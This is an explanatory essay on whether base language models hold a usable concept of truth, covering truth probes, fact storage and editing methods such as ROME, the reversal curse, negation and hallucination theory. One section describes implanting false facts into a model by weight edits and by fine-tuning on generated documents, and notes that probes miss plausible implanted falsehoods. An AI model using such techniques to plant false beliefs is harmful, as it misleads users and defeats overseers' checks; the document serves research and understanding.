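# Do Base Language Models Have a Usable Concept of Truth? The "Capital of France Is Berlin" Example

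## What the example asks about a base model

A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A base model, also known as a pretrained model, has been trained only to predict the next token. Developers show it passages from a vast collection of books, web pages, forum threads and code, and adjust its numbers so that it gives more probability to whatever came next. Nobody labels the passages true or false, and the collection includes hoaxes, homework, jokes and fiction as well as encyclopedias. It is therefore far from obvious that a model trained on it learns anything worth calling a concept of truth, or that people could use such a concept if it did.

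The example is a false sentence, "The capital of France is Berlin." Researchers use many like it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), for instance, includes "The capital city of France is Rome." A competent base model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". What happens inside the model, and to its later predictions, when the next word is "Berlin" instead?

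### From text to prediction

Training scores each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss depends on what the document says, not on whether it is true. If a document gives Berlin as the capital of France, a model that gave Berlin a probability of 0.01 receives a loss of about 4.6, even though Berlin is not the capital.

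*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a language model's computation using a sentence about a baseball player, and the same steps apply to "The capital of France is Berlin." The model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists, the model's activations, pass through a stack of layers (60 in LLaMA 30b, a base model from Meta), and each layer recomputes every token's list from that list and those of earlier tokens. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's list at the last layer. Information only moves forward through the text, so the activations at "France" are the same whether Paris or Berlin follows, and any trace of the mismatch must be at "Berlin" or later.

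To look for such a trace, researchers build a probe, a simple classifier separate from the model. They feed the model many statements labelled true or false, record the activations at the end of each statement at a chosen layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels from those activations alone. Then they test it on statements that were not used to fit it. If it succeeds, the activations reflect some property that correlates with the labels, though that property may or may not be truth.

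The assistants most people use are chat models, which are base models that developers have trained further on dialogues to reinforce helpful and accurate replies. If a chat model is sensitive to truth, that sensitivity may come from the people who rated its answers. But acting like an assistant doesn't prove that a model has had this extra training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model will already serve as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue with one.

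### The same sentence in four documents

People write text, so predicting it well takes some understanding of people as well as facts about the world. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a man's former colleague asks him for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with the man's dilemma and his lukewarm reference, which takes some model of what each character knows and wants. A statement's speaker is whoever the text presents as its source, such as an author, a character or a website. What should come after "The capital of France is Berlin" depends heavily on the speaker.

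After "The capital of France is" in a geography textbook, a good predictor should put nearly all the probability on Paris. If the next word is Berlin, the most likely explanations are that the sentence belongs to a true-or-false exercise or a list of common mistakes, neither of which makes the book less reliable. The predictor should then expect "True or false?", a correction, or another statement for the reader to judge. Berlin could also be a misprint, which would help very little in predicting the next sentence unless two rows of a table had been swapped, in which case the table would also give Paris as the capital of Germany.

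On a pupil's test paper, "The capital of France is Berlin" is probably an honest mistake. Because the pupil has mixed up two European capitals, a good predictor should assign a higher probability to a wrong answer about Spain, but hardly change its prediction for 7 × 8. It should also predict the kinds of errors pupils make, such as Barcelona for Madrid rather than a random noun. If the teacher's marking follows, the right prediction is "Paris", so the predictor needs the correct answer available even when it assigns a lower probability to the pupil answering correctly.

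*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) lists three reasons why a person might say something false: they believe it, they mean to deceive, or they are just prone to making things up. A player bluffing in a quiz, where opponents may challenge an answer they doubt, might say that the capital of France is Berlin. She will stick to Berlin until somebody challenges her, she may well answer the next question correctly, and if she knew the right answer all along, she will whisper "Paris" to her team-mate. A rule that always expects more false statements after one would predict her answers poorly, since what she says next depends on what helps her win.

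In a novel set in an invented Europe, "The capital of France is Berlin" is not a mistake. The narrator is as reliable as before, and French ministers should soon be taking the train to Berlin. A model that kept reverting to Paris would predict the text less well. Further changes to the map should become more likely, but expectations about arithmetic and the boiling point of water should stay the same.

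So a predictor that does well in all four documents has to keep "this departs from the facts" apart from "this speaker is unreliable".

### Storage, registration, prediction, readout

Four questions about a base model follow, and people often run them together.

- Storage: does the model hold the factual association between France and Paris?
- Registration: when "Berlin" arrives, do the activations carry some mark that the sentence departs from that association?
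- Prediction: does the mark change what the model predicts this speaker will say next?
- Readout: can people read the mark from outside, or use it to get correct answers?

A model can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France without registering that "The capital of France is Berlin" is false. Completing the sentence only requires retrieving the capital, while registering the mismatch also requires comparing it with the word already there. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained from scratch on synthetic facts, memorisation came well before any separation of true from false. Low probability can't replace the comparison. A model may give Berlin a low probability, but it will also give a low probability to "The capital of France is overcrowded in August", which may be true. Deep into a novel in which Berlin is the capital of France, the model will give the false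 sentence a high probability.

A model could also register the mismatch without using it to predict the next answer. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding distinguishes between whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property and whether the system uses that information to perform its task, a distinction that *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates. The mismatch could produce a difference in the activations that no later layer uses. The activations would then differ after Paris and after Berlin, but the model would still predict the pupil's next answer exactly as if the pupil had got France right.

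The inference fails in the other direction too. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-authors assert one set of propositions, B-authors assert a different set, and the rest assert anything from either, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, to predict the text of 10,000 such documents, with no labels showing who wrote which. A linear classifier could then recover the kind of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, and when Andreas started the network from the average state for A-authors, it produced A-statements 89% of the time. Nothing in the data made A true and B false, so the network didn't need to represent truth to distinguish the kinds of author. A base model might likewise predict more errors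 from the pupil only because the answer "Berlin" and some shaky spelling resemble other test papers full of wrong answers.

As for readout, a model could use the mismatch in a form that no simple classifier detects, such as one coded differently for each subject. Conversely, a probe can extract accurate information that the model itself never acts on, and it is easier to be misled by this failure. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar case, in which a forecaster's uncle is always wrong about stocks. She does very well by reversing his tips. Her forecasts rest entirely on information from him, but they are not his views, and he keeps trading on his own bad ones. A probe can also track the wrong property. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that its own truth probes for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, fitted to plain statements without chat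 formatting, track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### A concept of truth, or a list of facts

Even if all four answers were yes for France, the result might apply only to France. A model could store thousands of separate associations and have a different mechanism for detecting mismatches with each one. The mechanism that detects the error in "The capital of France is Berlin" might then have nothing in common with the one that detects the error in "Two is larger than seven". For a concept of truth, one would want a single mechanism that detects both errors, as well as errors in subjects nobody has tested yet.

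Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) offer a way to make this precise in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They set out four requirements for counting an internal representation as "belief-like": accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what a probe decodes should be reasonably accurate on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as questions about capitals rather than monetary policy. The reason is that true beliefs ought to explain part of the model's success. But accuracy alone cannot show that a probe tracks truth, because researchers can only label settled, unambiguous statements, and on those, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that probes on LLaMA 30b scored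 well on plain statements but failed on statements containing "not".

Coherence has two parts. The decoded values should be consistent, under logic and under rephrasing, and they should be rich, meaning that they extend to logical combinations of sentences. If a model's activations mark "The capital of France is Berlin" as false, they should mark "The capital of France is not Berlin" as true, and "Berlin is France's capital" as false again. The advantage of coherence is that nobody needs the right answers to check it. The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, whichever it is. Its weakness is that impostors pass. Take any property *P*, for instance being commonly believed. For every statement *x*,

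$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1,$$

so "true and commonly believed" and its negation sum to one just as "true" and "false" do. Checking the other axioms of probability rules out some impostors, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it comes nowhere near isolating truth.

Uniformity requires the representation of truth to be the same across subjects and readable by the same method. If a model stored truth along one direction in its activations for cities and along the reverse of that direction for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes. They call the requirement pragmatic and allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though without a single representation that anyone could read. For the question about Berlin, the requirement is more than pragmatic, because tracking truth piecemeal is roughly what "a list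 of facts" means.

Use requires that the model tend to draw on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it computes its output probabilities. The natural test is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations and seeing how the predictions change. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then asking the model what to take out into the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, the representation affected its answer.

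The appropriate role is hard to identify. As they point out, a system that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs. The problem is acute for base models. On the pupil's test paper, a working truth signal should make the predicted answers wrong more often, and in the novel it should leave "Berlin" unchanged. Testing for use by checking whether the model's text becomes more accurate will miss both cases.

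### Tracks in the snow

These requirements do not distinguish carrying information from aiming at truth. Smoke carries information about fire, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) puts it, and thermometers carry information about temperature. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, add tracks in the snow, from which a person can learn about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it. Hase, who co-wrote that paper, uses a wolf in his version of the example in Filan's interview, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*.

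Hofweber and colleagues are willing to grant that a base model represents the world. They object that belief has truth as its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagining doesn't have this standard, so someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake. A base model is trained to match the distribution of text, so an internal state works as intended if it helps predict text, whether or not it is true. They conclude that base models as such do not generally have beliefs, but that models with further training for truthfulness might well have them.

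Levinstein and Herrmann had already answered a cruder version of this, the claim that a system that only predicts tokens cannot be tracking truth. An investor may care only about returns and still need accurate beliefs about companies. In the same way, a model might track truth because doing so helps it predict tokens, and whether a given model does this is an empirical question. Filan makes a similar reply to the wolf story, arguing that the snow contains information in its tracks but does not use it.

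Andreas would object to the search because he argues that, in a model trained on authors who contradict one another, beliefs exist only for the individual speakers it models in context. He sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about anything. His argument fits the toy encyclopedia exactly, but it fits the marked test paper less well because one shared fact about France makes both the pupil's wrong answer and the teacher's correction easier to predict.

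For a *usable* concept of truth, Filan's criterion seems the better guide. If a signal is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in the model's predictions, people can use it whether or not philosophers call it belief. The argument from standards of correctness still matters in practice, though. Hofweber and colleagues observe that a false but simpler picture of the world might lead to better predictions than a true one, and nothing in a base model's training would penalize it for being false. France is an easy case, because hardly anyone sincerely writes that its capital is Berlin. But if enough people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the log loss rewards a model for predicting Sydney.

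## How pretrained models store and recall a fact such as France's capital

A base model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" using only the prompt and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from two base models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Both are much smaller than current models, so some details may not carry over.

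Researchers split such a fact into a subject (France), a relation (having as its capital) and an attribute (Paris). They also split each layer of the model into two parts. Attention lets a token's activations take in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

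Here $x_i^{\ell}$ stands for the activations of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ for the attention contribution, and $m_i^{\ell}$ for the feed-forward contribution. Because each layer adds to the activations rather than replacing them, information about France can build up at the token "France" over many layers.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward contribution has the form of a lookup:

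$$m = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $k_i$ is a key and each $v_i$ is a value. The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero, so a key that doesn't match the activations $x$ contributes nothing, and a key that matches well adds a large multiple of its value.

To see what the keys match, researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer base model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the 25 passages that triggered each key most strongly and found a recurring pattern for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows.

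The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the token following the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical passage activated hundreds of memory cells per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual cell. A single memory cell is therefore unlikely to hold "France, capital, Paris".

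### Three steps from "France" to "Paris"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model that it completed correctly.

First, the early layers add related information to the model's representation of the subject. The researchers converted the activations at the subject's last token into a ranked list of words and examined the top 50. In the later layers, close to half of these words came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For "France", it would presumably include "Paris" among many other words related to France. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 XL, the share of related words fell by about 88%, but switching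 off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation reaches the last position, "is" in the example. The researchers tested this by preventing the last token from attending to particular earlier words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, at later layers. Information about "capital" therefore reaches the last position before information about France does.

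Finally, attention extracts the attribute. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top word. Before that update, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words encoded in the subject's representation, so attention was selecting the answer rather than copying the top-ranked word. In 30% of these extractions (39% in GPT-J), the weights of some attention head linked the subject to the attribute, so attention seems to store some associations as well as move them.

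This account leaves about a third of the answers unexplained, and the roles of feed-forward layers and attention vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but found that Qwen-type models concentrate factual associations more in attention.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

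Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already approached storage from another side, with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose right completion is "Seattle":

1. A clean run, in which the researchers record all the activations.
2. A corrupted run, in which they add random noise to the subject's tokens at the input, so that the model usually loses the answer.
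3. A corrupted run with one repair, in which they copy the clean activations back in at a single token and layer and let the model carry on.

If restoring one set of activations brings "Seattle" back, those activations carried information that mattered for the answer. Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6.

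Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up facts as the model reads the end of the subject's name. To test this, they rewrote facts directly with a method they called ROME. It treats one feed-forward weight matrix $W$ as a table from keys to values, computes a key $k_*$ that stands for the subject, and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely. It then changes the matrix to

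$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises which keys usually occur in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

The tests used false statements to which the unedited model assigned low probability. The GPT-J results below include ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) for comparison.

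| GPT-J | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when rephrased | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

An edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL also changed what the model wrote about other parts of his life. It wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Cruder editing methods led the model to contradict itself. After one of them, it wrote in one continuation that Curie developed vaccines and in another that he discovered radium.

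If an edit changes a model's answer for the capital of France to Berlin, its answer to "In which city does the French president live?" should probably change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested for such consequences and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them.

### Many layers could store a fact

ROME's success at editing facts doesn't prove that causal tracing found where the model stores them. If it had, edits should work best at the layers where tracing gives a strong signal for the particular fact being edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found no such pattern. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone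 explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME edits achieved at least 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that people usually edit. The researchers suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

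Causal tracing may still correctly show where information flows during recall. But a successful edit is poor evidence that anyone has found the original fact, let alone removed it. A base model edited to say "Berlin" might still store the old association with Paris in layers that the edit overrode.

### Facts that run one way

In the formula for feed-forward layers, keys retrieve values but not the reverse. *DiffER* (2026) connects this one-way design to models' failure to recall facts in the reverse of the order they learned them. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts it had learned with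 the name first, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. The gap is smaller for real facts. GPT-4, a chat model, named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, and the base models of the Llama-1 family had the same bias.

Models easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so their failure to reverse a stored fact is a problem of recall rather than logic. France and Paris are largely unaffected, because training text contains many sentences linking them in both directions. A model could therefore detect the error in "The capital of France is Berlin" in two ways, by recalling Paris from France or Germany from Berlin. For a claim about an obscure composer, it may have only one way to detect an error.

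Later work weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-parameter pretrained model's success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models trained to fill in masked words, which can answer in both directions, and found signs that they store each direction separately.

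*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When the chat model GPT-5 had to answer at once, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts if the question ran in the original direction and 74% if the question was reversed. Letting it reason first shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. A model can therefore recognise an answer that it fails to produce, and judging "The capital of France is Berlin" is closer to recognition than to recall. Still, choosing the best of four options is easier than judging a single statement without alternatives, and a chat model's skill at tests may come partly from its training after pretraining.

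### The trouble with "not"

Early pretrained models mostly ignored negation. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested several, including BERT, which predicts missing words anywhere in a sentence rather than the next token. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and was slightly more confident about the second. The paper lists "The capital of X is not" among the few successes because the top predictions were words such as "listed" and "known" instead of cities, but a model only needs to know which phrases are common to make those predictions.

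In their second test, they put a wrong word in front of a sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can", and BERT completed the sentence with "talk". A wrong answer can become more likely merely because the text has mentioned it. If a base model is given "The capital of France is Berlin" and then assigns Berlin a higher probability in a later answer, this effect could explain the increase without any judgement about the speaker.

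According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no better, or even worse, at handling negation, and that only training on instructions helped. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that open and commercial models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases when "not" was added to a question. The open models changed their answer less often when they were more confident in the original one. Adding "not" might therefore be especially unlikely to change a confident answer such as Paris for the capital of France. This failure is in the answers models give, and is separate from the failure of probes on negated sentences.

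### When training implants a false fact

Recall experiments can't show whether a model treats a rewritten fact like its other knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this on a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct weight edit in the tradition of ROME, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that presupposed the false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

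The weight edits performed poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not others. Training on documents worked much better. A model trained on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature in related tasks, and models trained this way usually kept to their false facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted ones. For most facts, except the most blatant falsehoods, the probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

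A stricter test, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, looked for a single direction in the activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. The resulting probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe partly picked up how unusual a statement was. The model implanted with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

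"The capital of France is Berlin" is a blatant falsehood. Countless documents about French politics, travel and history in a model's training data treat Paris as the capital, and a new association has to compete with all of them. Plausible falsehoods are more worrying for anyone trying to read truth from a model, because enough consistent text can apparently make them look like knowledge.

### What happens at "Berlin"

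Once the model has read "The capital of France is", its activations at "is" favour "Paris". If the next word is "Berlin", enrichment at that token should add information about Germany, and attention can still retrieve information from "France" and "is", so the model has access to all the information it needs to detect the mistake.

A model that reads "The capital of France is Berlin" may recall Paris, but recall alone doesn't compare Paris with Berlin. The next token is probably a full stop, which the model can predict without making that comparison. Ravfogel and colleagues found a toy transformer that compares recalled and stated attributes, but training will favour such a comparison only if it improves predictions later in the text.

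## Why predicting text could reward noticing false statements

Checking "Berlin" against "Paris" can help the model only when the same speaker makes another claim and the model has to predict how it ends. How much it helps depends on how well one mistake by a speaker predicts another.

### From one wrong capital to the next answer

Suppose that nine speakers in ten are careful and get 1% of their statements wrong, while one in ten is careless and gets half of them wrong. At the start of a document, with no evidence about who is writing, the next statement is true with probability

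$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.941.$$

Then the speaker states that the capital of France is Berlin. The probability of meeting a careful speaker who makes an error is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability of meeting a careless speaker who makes one is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$\Pr(\text{careless} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.05}{0.009 + 0.05} \approx 0.85.$$

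The next statement is now true with probability 0.15 × 0.99 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.57. A second error makes it almost certain that the speaker is careless and lowers the probability to 0.50. Further errors barely change it, because careless speakers are right half the time.

| What the speaker has said so far | Probability that the speaker is careless | Probability that the next statement is true |
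|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| One error | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Two errors | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| One error, then one true statement | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| One error, then six true statements | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Each false statement multiplies the odds that the speaker is careless by 50, whereas each true statement only roughly halves them. So it takes six true statements in a row to offset the false one about Berlin.

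The speaker's reliability is a latent variable, meaning something that isn't written in the text but helps to predict it. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a coin's bias, which nobody sees but helps to predict the next toss. A speaker's reliability is harder to infer in one respect, because the result of a toss is visible, while whether "Berlin" was right isn't marked in the text. A predictor can make the update from 0.94 to 0.57 only if it can tell that the statement is false.

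The update lowers the log loss for predicting whether the second statement is true by 0.038 on average, compared with always predicting 0.94. Most of that reduction (0.033) comes from the 6% of documents that open with an error. The reduction would be smaller if other features of the text already indicated how careful the speaker was. Suppose poor spelling had already raised the probability of a careless speaker to 0.85. The error about Berlin would then lower the chance that the second statement is true only from 0.57 to 0.50, so a model that is good at inferring carelessness from style has less to gain from checking facts.

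### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that text in general is somewhat like what these speakers say. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. When a writer calls the moon landing a hoax, a model that detects the false statement can assign a higher probability to the same writer adding that the Earth is flat.

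The hypothesis resembles an older explanation based on personas, which are groups of speakers who write alike and whom a model predicts in the same way. Some personas are truthful and others are not, and a model might tell them apart by their wording, such as the formal prose of an encyclopedia. Ravfogel and colleagues removed this cue by using artificial data in which the only way to tell a reliable sequence from an unreliable one is to know the facts.

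Each sequence pairs a subject *x* with an attribute *y*, then a second subject *x′* with an attribute *y′*, as in France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British. A hidden bit *T* is true with probability *ρ*. If *T* is true, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random draws from a set of |*A*| possible attributes.

Now take a model that has memorised every fact and has to predict *y′*. If it ignores *T*, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|*A*| and each wrong one a probability of β = (1 − ρ)/|*A*|. Its average log loss is then

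$$L_{\text{without}} = -\alpha \ln \alpha - (|A|-1)\,\beta \ln \beta.$$

If it knows *T*, it has no loss on true sequences and a loss of ln |*A*| on random ones:

$$L_{\text{with}} = (1-\rho)\ln |A|.$$

As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two approaches the binary entropy of *ρ*, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is:

$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \;\to\; H_2(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

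With many attributes, the model can infer *T* from the first pair, because a random attribute almost never matches the subject by accident. The saving shrinks with fewer attributes. If there are only two and *ρ* is 0.5, it is 0.22 instead of 0.69, because half of the random attributes are correct anyway.

| Share of true sequences, *ρ* | Greatest saving in log loss (natural logarithms) | The same in bits |
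|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.08 |

Mostly accurate text is like the last row, where the saving is about a twelfth of its maximum. Knowing *T* saves only 0.01 on a true sequence but 4.6 on one of the rare false ones, where a model that ignored *T* would have put nearly all its probability on the correct attribute. Most tokens in real text also don't answer a factual question. If one in fifty did, the average saving would be about 0.001 per token, and learning almost any common turn of phrase might save more.

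So the incentive in accurate text is weak but not zero. It recurs at every later claim in a long document, and toy models trained on these sequences did eventually separate true from false at *ρ* = 0.99. But the derivation also generously assumes that a false first statement guarantees a random second one. In the example with careful and careless speakers, 94.1% of statements are true. At that rate, the saving would be 0.22 if all of a speaker's statements shared one bit. The actual saving was 0.038, about a sixth as much, because careless speakers are often right.

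The derivation also uses the same bit for every subject, an assumption that favors one concept of truth over many separate checks, when which of these a model has is the question. A pupil who puts Berlin in France may still know that 7 × 8 is 56, so a model would predict that pupil better by tracking "weak at geography" than "unreliable". The moon-landing writer is wrong about more than one subject, but "conspiracy theorist" might predict the next claim better than "wrong" does. A general truth signal is useful for predicting speakers whose errors spread across unrelated subjects, such as people who make things up, but the derivation doesn't establish how much text they write.

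### A count that measures something else

Do false statements cluster in real documents? Ravfogel and colleagues looked for an answer in a dataset described by Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, in which each event mentioned in a text has a label for whether it happened. They kept 71,274 mentions with a "certain" label, from 2,913 documents. About 2.1% of these were "certain-false". If such labels fell at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. (In the example with careful and careless speakers, two statements by one speaker are both false about seven times as often as chance predicts.)

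The label "certain-false" marks an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge events only by the text, without outside knowledge. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the negative label, even though the sentence may be accurate. Because the label doesn't mean that the author made an error, the result doesn't support the hypothesis.

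The documents are also unlikely to contain clusters of false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *MAVEN* that they took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. About a third of the full collection is about military conflicts, and hurricanes, attacks on civilians and concert tours are also common. An article about a failed siege or a cancelled tour will naturally mention several things that didn't happen. The count therefore shows that reports of non-events cluster, but it isn't evidence that false statements do.

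The hypothesis may still be right, since some websites plausibly contain many errors and others few. A direct test would need fact-checked claims grouped by speaker. The indirect evidence is that Llama 3 8B, a base model, assigns less probability to correct answers after false sentences, though this could have other causes.

### Good prediction as a test of validity

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why base models produce plausible falsehoods. They prove a link between writing valid text and recognising it, and their argument doesn't depend on speakers who vary in reliability.

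"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. Any base model can then serve as a simple classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. Suppose the plausible wrong endings to "The capital of France is" are 200 other cities, so the threshold is 0.005. If a base model gives Paris a probability of 0.95 and Berlin 0.002, the classifier accepts Paris and rejects Berlin.

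To score the classifier, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Write err for the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err<sub>c</sub> for the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{c} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where *δ* measures miscalibration. They use the inequality to show that a model must make errors wherever validity is hard to judge. Rearranged, it limits how badly the classifier can do:

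$$\text{err}_{c} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right).$$

If 4% of a model's output is wrong, and the other two terms are 0.01 each, the classifier misjudges at most 3% of the test items. This holds under conditions, some of them demanding:

- The training text contains no errors.
- The wrong items in the test are uniformly random errors, not the tempting ones that people tend to make.
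- Plausible errors far outnumber valid texts.
- The model is calibrated in a particular sense: the total probability it gives to texts above the threshold matches how often such texts occur in the training data.
- The model's own output is seldom wrong.

Pretraining tends to produce this calibration. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities slightly would reduce its log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* equals the magnitude of the loss's slope under such scaling, so *δ* is zero when the loss is at a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. They also reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

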